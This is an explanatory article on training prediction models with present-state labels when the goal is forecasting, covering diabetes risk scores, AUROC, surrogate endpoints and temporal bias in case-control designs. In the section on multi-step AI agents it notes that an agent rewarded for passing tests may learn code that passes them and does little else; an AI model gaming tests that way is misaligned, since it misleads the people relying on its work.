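# Snapshot labels and trajectory goals: training models to forecast from early observations

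## Labels about the present and questions about the future

Many machine-learning models learn from snapshot labels, which record the state of a person, a conversation or a computer system at one moment. Examples include a blood test result and a moderator's verdict that a comment is rude. The people who use these models often want to predict a later event or state, called the trajectory target, such as a patient falling ill or a conversation turning hostile.

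The diabetes questionnaire in *Development and validation of a patient self-assessment score for diabetes risk* is a clear example. Bang, Edwards and colleagues (2009) used a US health survey that had measured adults' fasting blood glucose. They identified people whose glucose reached the diabetic threshold of 126 mg/dL but who had no known diabetes. Age, sex, family history, high blood pressure, obesity and physical activity, all of which people can easily report, were associated with that result. Each answer earns points, and a person with five or more should have a blood test. In the survey data, this rule selected 35% of adults and caught 79% of those with undiagnosed diabetes.

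The score was fitted to recognise who has diabetes now, but health agencies also use it to help choose who gets support to prevent the disease. An adaptation of it, the *Prediabetes Risk Test* (2020) from the American Diabetes Association and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), is one way to qualify for a yearlong lifestyle programme for people at high risk of type 2 diabetes. Under the CDC's *Diabetes Prevention Recognition Program Standards and Operating Procedures* (2024), an overweight adult with a positive result can join without a blood test, but nobody already diagnosed with diabetes may enrol.

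The form's stated purpose is to find prediabetes, meaning raised glucose short of the diabetic range, but that is also a present state. *Comparison of screening scores for diabetes and prediabetes* (Poltavskiy, Kim and Bang, 2016) explains that the original model's outcome was undiagnosed diabetes, and that the same points are used for prediabetes with a cut-off of four instead of five.

### Learning from labels and measuring the result

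In supervised learning, a program works through many examples, each with an attached answer called the label, and adjusts its internal numbers until its own answers come close to the labels. For the diabetes score, each example is one survey participant, with age, weight and so on as the inputs and a yes or no from the blood test as the label. Given enough examples and a flexible enough model, the output approaches the probability that a person with those inputs has a "yes" label. The procedure doesn't depend on how people later use the output, so a mismatch between the label and that use can go unnoticed.

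The observation time is the moment when the model must make its prediction, using only what is available by then. The horizon is how far past that moment the target lies. If a woman fills in the form on 1 March 2026 and wants to know whether she will have diabetes by 1 March 2028, the observation time is 1 March 2026 and the horizon is two years. The glucose label behind the score has a horizon of zero.

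Fixing a horizon takes some care. Bora, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Risk of Developing Diabetic Retinopathy using Deep Learning*, used photographs of the retina to predict whether a diabetic patient's healthy eye would develop retinopathy, damage to the retina's small blood vessels, within two years. They counted an eye as a case if a visit found the disease within two years or in the month after. They counted it as a non-case only if a visit after the two-year mark, or in the last month before it, found the eye still clear. For an eye with neither kind of visit, follow-up ended before anyone knew the two-year outcome, which statisticians call censoring.

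Researchers most often judge a model by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, a model might give scores of 7 and 4 to two people with a disease, and 5, 3 and 2 to three people without it. There are six ways to pair someone who has the disease with someone who doesn't, and the person with the disease has the higher score in five of them. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

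Ahn, Yoon and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of Non-Laboratory and Laboratory Prediction Models for Current and Future Diabetes*, tested the American score and 16 others on visitors to a health-screening centre in Seoul. The American score had an AUROC of 0.776 for detecting undiagnosed diabetes on the day of the visit. Among people without diabetes at a first visit, its AUROC was 0.688 for predicting diabetes found at a second visit, on average 6.2 years later.

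Some of that drop surely has causes other than the label. All 17 scores did worse on the later outcome, including a Finnish and a Thai score built to predict future cases, and six years is a long time to forecast. The label may also have contributed. The American score's performance fell the most, taking it from third place to joint tenth, while the Finnish score rose from seventh to second. But a Chinese score for undiagnosed diabetes declined no more than the Finnish one. Only 136 people in the follow-up group developed diabetes, so the estimates are imprecise and the changes in ranking are suggestive at best.

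*Development and Validation of a Simple Risk Score* (Bernabe-Ortiz, Smeeth and colleagues, 2016) describes a score from Peru that was also trained on undiagnosed diabetes, using only age, family history and waist size. Its AUROC dropped only slightly, from 0.68 for current cases to 0.66 for new cases over roughly the next two and a half years. So a snapshot label can be good enough, at least where the same traits identify people who are ill and people who soon will be.

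AUROC measures only how well a model ranks people by risk. Calibration measures how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among people to whom a model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should go on to have the event. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. When Bora and colleagues took their retina model from the United States to Thailand, where fewer eyes developed the disease, it overestimated the risk. They corrected this by multiplying every prediction by 0.65. The AUROC stayed at 0.70 because the ranking didn't change.

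### Detection and forecasting

Medical statisticians call models that answer these two questions diagnostic and prognostic. In the reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, a diagnostic model estimates whether a disease is present at the moment of prediction, and a prognostic model estimates whether an event will occur within a set period. Detection and forecasting are broader terms that also apply to conversations and software. Ordinary speech blurs the distinction. People tend to take "risk score" to mean the risk of getting a disease, but Mainous, Diaz and Everett (2007) pointed out that most scores called diabetes risk scores estimate the likelihood of already having undiagnosed diabetes.

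A forecaster differs from a detector in the date of its label. Both use only present and past information, and a present measurement may predict the future very well. In Seoul, two blood measurements from the first visit predicted later diabetes with an AUROC of 0.838, well above any questionnaire, though Ahn and colleagues fitted and tested that model on the same people, which inflates the figure.

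A short piece of algebra makes the gap exact. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting Irreversible Disease via Progression Learning*, studied an eye condition in schoolchildren that does not go away once it has appeared. For such a disease, with every probability taken given what doctors can observe today:

P(ill later) = P(ill now) + P(well now) × P(ill later, if well now)

A snapshot label trains a model to estimate the chance that a person is already ill. Suppose Anna has a 10% chance of being ill already and, if she is well, a 5% chance of falling ill within the horizon. Ben has a 2% chance of being ill already and, if he is well, a 30% chance of falling ill. A perfect detector of current illness ranks Anna higher, but Ben is more likely to be ill later, at 31.4% against Anna's 14.5%. If a prevention programme first uses a blood test to exclude everyone who is already ill, the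 remaining risk is 5% for Anna and 30% for Ben. A dataset that contains each person once, on one day, has no direct evidence about the chance that a well person will fall ill.

For illnesses that pass, the first term needs another factor, the chance that a person who is ill now will still be ill later. Present-state cues, which are features that show what is already the case, can mislead here because they may not predict what will follow. *Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction* (2025) addresses this problem with instructions in the prompt. The language model is given the record of one hospital visit and asked about the next, and is told not to assume that a disease present at the first visit persists to the second. For acute conditions such as a heart attack or a stroke, it is told to answer "No" unless the record shows that the problem is continuing or recurring.

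A model with suitable inputs also needs a label from the future if it is to forecast. Costa, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research*, use depression in pregnancy as their example. A diagnostic model would identify women who are depressed now, while a prognostic model would identify, at the start of pregnancy, women likely to become depressed. The best single predictor of a woman's depression score was her score on an anxiety questionnaire, but the women completed both at the same time, so the anxiety score should not be used in a forecast. Leaving out such variables, and others that a clinic could not easily obtain early on, cut the candidate predictors from more than 83 to 15. But the data came from a cross-sectional survey, so the label still described a woman's symptoms at the time she answered.

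### Why snapshots are so common

Snapshot labels take little time and effort to collect because each case is measured or judged once, with no wait for an outcome. They are also available for everyone, whereas later outcomes are known only for people who come back. Bora and colleagues had 503,527 eyes to train on, all with a current disease grade, but only 25,211 of them, about 5%, had a known outcome at two years. They still used the rest by training one model to both grade current disease and predict later disease. Ahn and colleagues could test scores for current diabetes on 26,675 people, but they had only 3,029 for future diabetes, and those took more than five years to accumulate.

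*Deep Learning for Longitudinal Medical Imaging* (Mussa, Tak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 102 studies that fed sequences of scans to a model. Most of the studies classified present disease, although scans taken over time are a natural basis for forecasts. The review suggests that the lack of datasets that follow patients over time is perhaps the main barrier to progress.

Poltavskiy and colleagues make a reasonable case for deliberately reusing a detector. They argue that one familiar score for closely related conditions may be better than many separate ones, because it confuses patients and doctors less and lets good models be used more widely. Their point about convenience is fair, but data are needed to determine whether two conditions are close enough to share a score.

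### Label errors, leakage and changed populations

Three better-known faults resemble this one. The simplest is random label error, where some labels record a fact incorrectly. *Multi-task Prediction of Disease Onsets from Longitudinal Lab Tests* (2016) counts a disease as present only if its code appears in at least two different months, because doctors sometimes enter a suspected diagnosis that turns out to be mistaken. Better measurement and more data both help with errors of this kind, but neither turns a label about today into one about next year.

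Leakage occurs when a model is trained or tested on information that would not be available at the time of prediction. For example, a model might "predict" a complication from billing codes written at discharge. The fix is to reconstruct the record as it stood at the observation time and use nothing else. But Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) stress in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that a model can pass this check and still rely on signs that a doctor has already noticed the problem, such as an urgent test order. This has been a persistent difficulty for sepsis models.

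The third fault is a change of population between training and use. *Independent external validation and comparison of prevalent diabetes risk prediction models* reports on five models for current undiagnosed diabetes in a mixed-ancestry group in South Africa. Their AUROCs were similar, from 0.64 to 0.68, but the Cambridge model overestimated the number of cases by 81% and the Finnish model underestimated it by 74%. The label matched the question, since both concerned current diabetes, but the people differed from those in the training data. The same fault can occur when the label concerns the future. *Out-of-distribution Reject Option Method for Dataset Shift Problem in Early Disease Onset* (2024) uses diagnosis within one year of a health check as the label, and addresses the risk that such a model will be used on people unlike those in its training data.

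A model can be free of all three faults and still estimate a present state when the goal is to predict a future one. If the diabetes questionnaire had flawless blood tests, answers given before anyone drew blood, and users from the same population as the survey, its score would be an excellent estimate of who has diabetes today. Validation on new data would not reveal the problem if the new data had the same kind of label. Poltavskiy and colleagues tested the score on survey participants from 2009 to 2012, got an AUROC of 0.77, and reasonably called this external and temporal validation. The survey years were later than those used to build the score, but the outcome was still each participant's state when examined.

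### Patients, conversations and agents

In clinical prognosis, the snapshot is usually a diagnosis, a test result or a doctor's recorded action, and the target is an illness or death hours or years later. The records are large, but doctors write them while treating the patient, so both the label and the inputs partly reflect what the doctors already thought.

In content moderation, a label on a single comment records whether that comment is rude. A moderator who hopes to step in early wants to know whether a conversation that is still civil will turn into a fight, and the model has to predict this from the prefix, the part of the conversation that has happened so far.

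The third setting, AI agents that work over many steps, needs a second kind of training called reinforcement learning. A program called an agent takes actions and receives numbers called rewards, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. An episode is one attempt at a task, from start to finish. A coding agent's episode might begin with a bug report, run through forty steps of reading files, editing and testing, and end when the agent submits its fix. The agent may receive a reward after each step, such as a point whenever a test passes, or a single reward at the end for the result of the whole episode, called an outcome reward.

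A passed test at step twelve is a snapshot. The trajectory target may be a working fix at step forty, or software that still runs a month after the episode ends. The diabetes score does not change a person's glucose, but an agent changes its behaviour to earn more reward, so a poor label here does more than make a ranking worse. If the agent is rewarded for passing tests, it may learn to write code that passes those tests and does little else.

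## Testing whether a present-state label can stand in for a later outcome

The Peruvian diabetes score was trained only to detect existing diabetes, but it predicted new cases almost as well as it detected existing ones. A short derivation gives one condition under which this should happen.

Let S be the present state, equal to 1 if a person is in it and 0 if not. Let Y be the later outcome, and x everything the model can observe about the person. Everyone is either in the state or out of it, so the chance of the outcome splits into two parts:

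P(Y=1 | x) = P(Y=1 | S=1, x) × P(S=1 | x) + P(Y=1 | S=0, x) × P(S=0 | x)

This equation always holds. Now assume that Y depends on x only through S, so that among people in the same state nothing in x changes the chance of Y. Then everyone in the state has the same chance of the outcome, a, and everyone out of it has the same chance, b. Since P(S=0 | x) equals 1 − P(S=1 | x), the equation simplifies to:

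P(Y=1 | x) = b + (a − b) × P(S=1 | x)

Let a be the rate of the later outcome Y among people in the present state S, and b the rate among everyone else. If a and b are the same for all kinds of people, the probability of Y is a linear function of the probability of S. If a exceeds b, people more likely to be in the state now are also more likely to have the outcome later, so a perfect model of S ranks people exactly as a perfect model of Y would. If a equals b, the state carries no information about the outcome. If a is below b, the ranking is reversed, which can happen when doctors treat everyone they find in the state and the treatment works well.

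The probability of being in the state differs from the probability of the outcome, even when both rank people in the same order. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.02, a person with a 90% chance of being in the state has a 27% chance of the outcome, and a person with a 10% chance of being in the state has a 5% chance. A developer who knows the outcomes of some people can estimate a and b and convert one probability to the other. With these values, a clinic that wanted to treat everyone whose risk of the outcome exceeded 10% would set its cut-off at a state probability of about 29%.

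Research on label noise uses the same equation, with the true label as S and the label after random flipping as Y. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, require the two flip rates to add up to less than one, which is the condition that a exceeds b. They prove that the ranking is preserved under a broad range of noise, including some noise that flips borderline cases more often. Having the same a and b for everyone is therefore sufficient to preserve the ranking, but not necessary. Cut-offs are harder to preserve. Even if both labels flip at the same rate, one half is the only cut-off that stays correct without knowledge of that rate.

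The assumption is still strong. It fails for Anna and Ben because both are certain to be ill later if ill now (a = 1), but b is 5% for Anna and 30% for Ben.

### Prentice's criterion for surrogates

This problem also arises in clinical trials, where waiting for deaths can take many years and thousands of patients. Researchers therefore often use a surrogate, an early measurement that replaces the later outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition, under which a measurement is a surrogate for an outcome if a test of whether treatments affect the measurement differently is also a valid test of whether they affect the outcome differently.

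Prentice set two conditions that make this checkable. The surrogate must carry some information about the outcome, and patients with the same surrogate history must have the outcome at the same rate whichever treatment they received. Later writers call the second condition the Prentice criterion. For example, if tumour shrinkage is to replace survival in a cancer trial, patients whose tumours responded equally must die at the same rate on both drugs. A drug with life-threatening side effects would fail the criterion because those effects change survival without changing the tumour.

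For a yes-or-no surrogate, Prentice derived the same straight line as above, with death rates in place of probabilities. In Prentice's example, advanced breast cancer was the surrogate for death in screening trials, and the condition "a exceeds b" became the condition that advanced cancer raises the risk of death at every follow-up time. Prentice also extended the criterion from treatments to any exposure or personal characteristic. Applied to a model's inputs x, the criterion becomes the assumption that Y depends on x only through S.

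*Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (2026) uses a more recent condition that is easier to meet. It requires only that treatment make no difference to the later outcome among patients with the same surrogate value and baseline characteristics. Age may then predict death among patients with equal tumour responses, as long as treatment doesn't. This condition suits comparisons of treatments, and similar conditions support the surrogate index, a training method that combines early measurements into a predicted outcome. But meeting this condition doesn't make S a good label for ranking patients, because a forecaster uses baseline characteristics such as age to make predictions.

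Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might serve in a comparison of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of cholesterol drugs. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) gives cholesterol as a real example. Statins lower it and reduce heart attacks and strokes. Hormone therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers it, but raised the number of cardiac events in a randomised trial.

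### The surrogate paradox

Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared these drugs with a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, coined the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate helps the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even when a surrogate meets the formal definitions then in use, including one under which the treatment can affect the outcome only through the surrogate.

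This can happen even without a bypass. Suppose a drug gives 60 of 100 patients a healthy test result that makes no difference to their survival. The other 40 would have a healthy result without the drug but lose it on the drug, and they survive only if they have it. The drug raises the number of healthy results from 40 to 60, and a healthy result never harms anyone, but 40 patients die who would otherwise have lived.

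When the surrogate is a yes-or-no state, meeting the Prentice criterion with a above b guarantees the right direction on average, because the straight-line formula then applies to each treatment group. This guarantee does not hold for a graded measurement. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) points out that the paradox remains possible without some guarantee of monotonicity, meaning that better values of the surrogate never go with worse outcomes. Suppose 100 people with high blood sugar each have a 12% chance of dying. A drug brings 80 of them to a normal level, where the risk is 5%, and pushes the other 20 dangerously low, where the risk is 50%. Average blood sugar falls, but expected deaths rise from 12 to 14.

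An average can also hide harm to individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives a constructed example in which the surrogate meets the Prentice criterion, the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, and a better surrogate never worsens anyone's outcome. The treatment improves the outcome by three percentage points on average but harms 23.5% of people.

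A surrogate can also mislead when it is highly correlated with the outcome. Baker and Kramer show that even if the correlation is perfect within each treatment group, the surrogate can suggest the wrong treatment is better, because the line relating surrogate to outcome may be steeper in one group. Their example is adenomas, bowel growths that sometimes turn into cancer. If only some adenomas can become cancerous, a treatment could reduce the total number while leaving more of the dangerous ones. Something similar happened in a trial of the drug finasteride, where fewer men on the drug had prostate cancer but a larger share of them had high-grade tumours. A detector trained on the label "adenoma" would have the same problem, because the label doesn't distinguish adenomas that can become cancerous from those that can't.

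The paradox concerns attempts to change S, so it applies to an AI agent rewarded for passing tests but not to a forecaster whose predictions nobody acts on.

Statisticians have proposed many safeguards since 2007. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes several, including conditions that researchers can test on data. But *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) explains that such a test needs an earlier study that recorded both the surrogate and the outcome. The new study has only the surrogate, and the relationship between the two may have changed. The paper's method simulates many relationships that differ somewhat from the old one and checks how often the new treatment would be harmful. If a small change could reverse the conclusion, the surrogate is risky to base a decision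 on.

Surrogates do sometimes work. Hsiao and colleagues cite Jardiance, a diabetes drug that US regulators approved because it lowered blood glucose. A later study found that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. They contrast Jardiance with aducanumab, which reduced plaque in the brains of Alzheimer's patients but, by their account, made no difference to how the patients fared.

### Outcome labels do not settle the present state

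Training on the later outcome Y instead is right if the goal is to forecast Y, but the resulting model's predictions may carry little information about S. To show why, Yang and colleagues use the straight-line formula, which they derive in an appendix on hospital records.

Suppose a model has learned the exact chance of a later complication for two groups of patients, 0.3 and 0.7. If everyone in the abnormal state has the complication and nobody else does, then a = 1 and b = 0, and the chances of being in the state now are also 0.3 and 0.7. If instead 80% of patients in the state have the complication, along with 20% of the others, the formula gives 0.3 = 0.2 + 0.6 × 1/6 for one group and 0.7 = 0.2 + 0.6 × 5/6 for the other, so the chances of being in the state are 1/6 and 5/6. Both accounts fit the outcome data perfectly, and no number of additional patients with outcome labels would distinguish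 them.

A hospital therefore can't tell who is deteriorating now from a well-calibrated forecast of complications alone. Yang and colleagues say that it also needs some direct labels of the state, or well-founded knowledge of how state and outcome are connected. If a and b are known and differ, the hospital can invert the formula to estimate the current state from the forecast.

Doctors often confuse Alzheimer's disease with Lewy body dementia early on, and only an autopsy can settle the diagnosis. In *Dynamic Classification of Latent Disease Progression with Auxiliary Surrogate Labels*, Cai, Zeng and colleagues (2024) combined autopsy results with doctors' earlier diagnoses and a model of how patients move between disease states over time. This allowed them to estimate the true state at visits where nobody had observed it, and they report much better accuracy in telling the two diseases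 apart.

### A thousand people

In this invented example, a snapshot label fails badly even though the usual statistic looks good. A clinic has 1,000 patients. S is a raised inflammation marker today, and Y is a hospital admission within the next year. Group A is 100 people who have just had an infection that will clear up. Group B is 100 people in the early stages of a serious disease that rarely raises the marker at this point. Group C is the other 800.

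| Group | People | Chance of S | In the state now | Chance of Y | Admitted later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.80 | 80 | 0.10 | 10 |
| B | 100 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.60 | 60 |
| C | 800 | 0.05 | 40 | 0.05 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | | 140 | | 110 |

Each model's only input is the group a person belongs to. The snapshot model has learned each group's exact chance of S and ranks the groups A, B, C, while the outcome model has learned each group's exact chance of Y and ranks them B, A, C.

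With ties counted as half, the snapshot model has an AUROC of 0.82 for S and 0.72 for Y. The outcome model has an AUROC of 0.77 for Y, which is the best possible for a model that sees only the group. If each team reported the AUROC on its own label, the snapshot model would appear better, at 0.82 against 0.77. When both models are scored on Y, the correct label, the outcome model is better by only 0.05.

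Now suppose the clinic has 100 places in a treatment programme. If it uses the snapshot model to fill them, it chooses group A and reaches 10 of the 110 people who will be admitted. With the outcome model, it chooses group B and reaches 60. A lottery would reach 11 on average, so the snapshot model is slightly worse than chance for this purpose.

The gap in AUROC is so small because the two models rank most pairs of patients the same way. There are 110 × 890 = 97,900 pairs of one patient who will be admitted and one who won't, and 85% of them include one of the 760 people in group C who stay out of hospital. The models rank all of those pairs the same way and differ only on the 5,800 pairs (6%) with one person from A and the other from B. The outcome model ranks 5,400 of these correctly and the snapshot model 400. Dividing the difference of 5,000 by 97,900 gives the gap of 0.05.

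But the 100 places all go to people at the top of the ranking, where the models' rankings differ. With 200 places, both models would select everyone in A and B, including the 70 later cases. AUROC does not depend on the number of places, so a developer who knows the clinic's capacity should also count the later cases among the people the clinic would treat.

The straight-line formula fails here, because a line drawn through groups A and C predicts that 6% of group B will be admitted, but the true figure is 60%. The table also shows that x predicts Y among people in the same state. Of the 80 people in group B without a raised marker, at least 40, or 50%, will be admitted, since people with a raised marker can account for at most 20 of the group's 60 admissions. Of the 760 people in group C without a raised marker, at most 40, or about 5%, will be admitted.

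### Questions to ask of a label

That last comparison suggests testing, on real data, whether anything in x still predicts Y among people in the same state. A developer can take people who are not in the state, follow them to the outcome, and try to predict it from x. If Y depends on x only through S, the AUROC should be close to 0.5. Prentice proposed a version for trials, which checks whether treatment still predicts death among patients with the surrogate event and, separately, among those without it.

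The Seoul diabetes study from Ahn and colleagues amounts to such a test. The American score still predicted later diabetes among people who didn't have it at the first visit, so the assumption is false for diabetes. Its failure is helpful here, because traits associated with having the disease are also associated with getting it later. The failure is harmful when a trait, such as membership of group B, raises the risk of the outcome much more than the chance of being in the state. So it matters which traits predict the outcome, as well as whether any do.

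Another question is whether the state resolves by itself. Yang and colleagues discuss patients whose recovery from surgery goes off course and then corrects itself. They count this as a real change of state but treat the later outcome as a separate target. When most cases resolve, a may be barely higher than b, and the useful thing to know is whether a particular case will last. Remeasuring some of the same people would show how many are still in the state and which traits they share.

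The link between S and Y also has to hold at the chosen forecast horizon, because a and b both depend on it. Suppose 5% of people have an irreversible disease now and 3% of healthy people develop it each year. After one year, about 36% of ill people will be new cases. After ten years, about 83% will be, so a label for who is ill today would miss most of the people a ten-year forecast is meant to find.

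A treatment may improve a surrogate well before it improves the outcome. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates and pointed to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the treated and control groups came to differ in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. Prentice suggested that lower risk factors may take a long time to have their full benefit, and may never make up for the earlier years of high risk.

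## Choosing when to observe and how far ahead to look

To train a model to forecast, the data must show each person at the right moment, as well as label them with a later event. Researchers using old records can see who fell ill and when, so they may count back from that date, for example by collecting each patient's records from three months before the diagnosis. The label then correctly describes a later event, but nobody using the finished model will know which patients are three months from a diagnosis.

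*Temporal bias in case-control design* (Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, 2021) calls this fault temporal bias. It arises in case-control studies, which compare people who had an event (the cases) with similar people who didn't (the controls).

### Counting back from the event

Yuan and colleagues describe the onset of a disease as a trajectory. Future cases start out like everyone else, move away from the healthy population at different speeds, and differ from it most when the event occurs. In retrospect, a researcher can place each case on this path by the number of days left before the event. Controls have no event to count from, so their position is unknown. A study that observes every case shortly before the event covers only the part of the path where cases and controls are easiest to tell apart. This biases the study only if its measurements change over time, so studies of inherited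 genes are unaffected.

In an invented example, a different ten of 1,000 people have a heart attack each month for a year, and a blood marker is raised only during the three months before an attack. A study that tests each case one month before the attack finds the marker raised in all 120 cases and in no controls, so the test looks perfect. A doctor who tests everyone on 1 January finds it raised in only the 30 people who will have an attack in January, February or March, and misses the other 90 who will have one that year. If the doctor takes a raised marker to mean an attack within a month, the doctor will be wrong about 20 of the 30.

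Yuan and colleagues give the historical example of Lyme disease, which starts with a tick bite, followed by a ring-shaped rash and then arthritis. The researchers who first described it in the 1970s studied patients who already had arthritis. They recognised the rash as a warning sign but not the earlier bite. A doctor who relied on their findings would have missed the disease in a patient who had only been bitten.

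The bias can also exaggerate a risk factor. One analysis of data from INTERHEART, an international case-control study, reported an association between heart attacks and lipoprotein(a), a protein in the blood. INTERHEART took blood from cases when they were in hospital with a heart attack. Yuan and colleagues estimated how strong the association would have been if the blood had come from random points on the way to the attack. To simulate those measurements, they gave each simulated case a healthy starting level, drew a curve from there to the level at the heart attack, and picked a random point on the curve. With gradual curves, the association was only 17% to 64% as strong as the reported one. It stayed close to full strength only if the level jumped at the very start and then remained high.

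The simulation assumes that levels rise before a heart attack, so it was bound to produce a weaker association. The wide range of results is more informative, because it shows how much the association depends on how levels changed before the attack, which nobody observed. Yuan and colleagues also checked the records of 7,128 patients with repeated tests and found that each patient's levels varied considerably. That is evidence against constant levels, but it doesn't establish that levels rise before an attack.

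In an earlier dissertation, *Robust Predictions With Observational Data*, Yuan (2020) identifies the same design in studies of hard-drive failures, severe weather and failed states.

### The childbirth experiment

To see how models trained this way behave in use, Yuan and colleagues built predictors of childbirth, an event with a well-known trajectory. Medical records from the nine months before a delivery contain many signs of pregnancy, while earlier records contain hardly any. Using US insurance claims for 2015, they selected 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December and matched them by age and postcode with 30,000 who did not give birth that year.

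Each model saw one month of a woman's records. In the case-control design, this was the month three months before the delivery, or before a matched date for the controls. In the cohort design, it was January for everyone. A cohort study follows a group forward from a starting point that doesn't depend on the outcome. Yuan and colleagues compared three combinations:

| Records used for training | Records used for testing | AUROC |
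|---|---|---|
| Three months before delivery | Three months before delivery | Highest |
| Three months before delivery | January | Lowest |
| January | January | In between |

The order was the same for both types of model tested. Logistic regression gives each kind of medical event a weight and adds up the weights, while a recurrent neural network, which is more complex, reads the events in sequence.

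Performance collapses in the middle row mainly because some women who give birth during the year are not yet pregnant in January. A woman who gives birth in April is about six months pregnant in January, so her January records resemble the training data. A woman who gives birth in December will not conceive until about March, so her January records contain no sign of a pregnancy. In the case-control training data, nearly every future mother had records showing a pregnancy, so the model confidently predicts that this woman will not give birth. Such false negatives caused most of the lost performance. Models trained on January records were less certain about women who gave birth in the last three months of the year, which was appropriate because those women's January records contain little evidence either way.

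The neural network did better than logistic regression when both were trained and tested on the case-control window, but worse when the case-control models were tested on January records. Yuan and colleagues conclude that better methods for an unrealistic task can worsen performance on the realistic one. A probable reason is that the network could learn finer details of what a woman's records look like six months into a pregnancy, including the order of tests and appointments. Those details help little with women at other stages, and not at all with women who are not yet pregnant. A developer who relied on case-control scores would therefore have chosen the model that did worse on the realistic task.

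Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that childbirth is an extreme case because its signs appear so abruptly. Every design used test data that were half mothers and half controls, so the experiment isolates the effect of the observation time. But it can't show whether the predicted probabilities would be right in a population where far fewer women give birth.

### Evidence from patient records

Three years earlier, Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the problem in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, using intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. One task was to predict whether a patient's blood potassium would be low within 12 hours. They built one dataset by observing patients 12 hours before each potassium test (backward) and another by observing them every 12 hours from admission (forward). A model trained on the backward data had an AUROC of 0.897 when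 tested on backward data, but only 0.740 when tested on forward data, which resemble actual use.

A model for predicting deaths in hospital scored 0.963 when it observed each patient 24 hours before death or discharge. Sherman and colleagues point out that this tests the model on the easy cases, because patients about to go home look much healthier than patients about to die.

Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021), in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, found a similar gap for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in 19,976 admissions to Danish hospital wards. When they worked backward from onset, observing septic patients 12 hours before it and the others at a random time, the best model had an AUROC of 0.906. For three designs that made predictions at regular intervals or whenever staff routinely assessed a patient, the best AUROCs were between 0.747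 and 0.779. Each design had its own test data, so these figures show how much easier the backward task is but don't rank the models on a common task. The backward model also treated high oxygen saturation as a sign of sepsis, which is medically wrong.

A test set drawn from the same data may not expose the problem. *Estimating Real World Performance of a Predictive Model* (Major, Jethani and Aphinyanaphongs) used four years of hospital admissions to predict which patients were in their last year of life. Counting back from the outcome yielded 23,579 admissions, while counting forward from admission yielded 92,148. The two models had similar overall results on internal test data, but the forward model was clearly better on a further year of admissions meant to imitate real use. The difference was larger on the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the flagged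 patients really are cases. The forward model scored 0.565 on this measure and the backward model scored 0.416.

In *Design matters in patient-level prediction*, Reps, Ryan and colleagues used US insurance claims to rebuild two published case-control models, one for dementia and one for type 2 diabetes. They trained a cohort version of each and tested both versions on people visiting a healthcare provider who did not yet have the disease. The table shows the results of this study and the earlier ones that used the same kind of realistic, forward-looking test for both models.

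| Study | Target | AUROC, trained counting back | AUROC, trained counting forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman and colleagues | Low potassium within 12 hours | 0.740 | 0.829 |
| Sherman and colleagues | Death in hospital | 0.831 | 0.882 |
| Major and colleagues | Death within a year | 0.832 | 0.883 |
| Reps and colleagues | Dementia within three years | 0.560 | 0.897 |
| Reps and colleagues | Type 2 diabetes within three years | 0.733 | 0.727 |

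The dementia result probably overstates the effect of the design, because the case-control model learned from records made two to three years before the diagnosis, whereas the cohort model used the most recent year. For diabetes, the design made almost no difference to the ranking. This may be because many risk factors for diabetes, such as obesity, change slowly, so the timing of the observations matters less.

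Both case-control models were still poorly calibrated. The dementia study had four controls for every case, so cases made up 20% of its training examples, far more than in the general population. Reps and colleagues accept that a carefully built case-control model can rank people well, but say developers must recalibrate it and test it on a cohort.

### Choosing a moment the user could know

The remedy starts with identifying when someone will use the forecast. Reps and colleagues use the example of predicting strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The observation time is the day a doctor first diagnoses it, and the target is a stroke between one day and five years later. For a disease that could affect anyone, the observation time might be a person's first medical visit in a given year. A doctor can recognise either moment when it comes. Reps and colleagues argue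 that any prediction problem can take this form.

Recent work often sets a clear observation time. *Machine learning prediction of sepsis in paralytic ileus using interpretable clinical models* describes a model for patients whose bowel has stopped moving. The main version uses only data from the first 12 hours after admission and leaves out treatments. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a review of models for children in intensive care, treats a clearly stated and enforced observation time as a mark of a good study.

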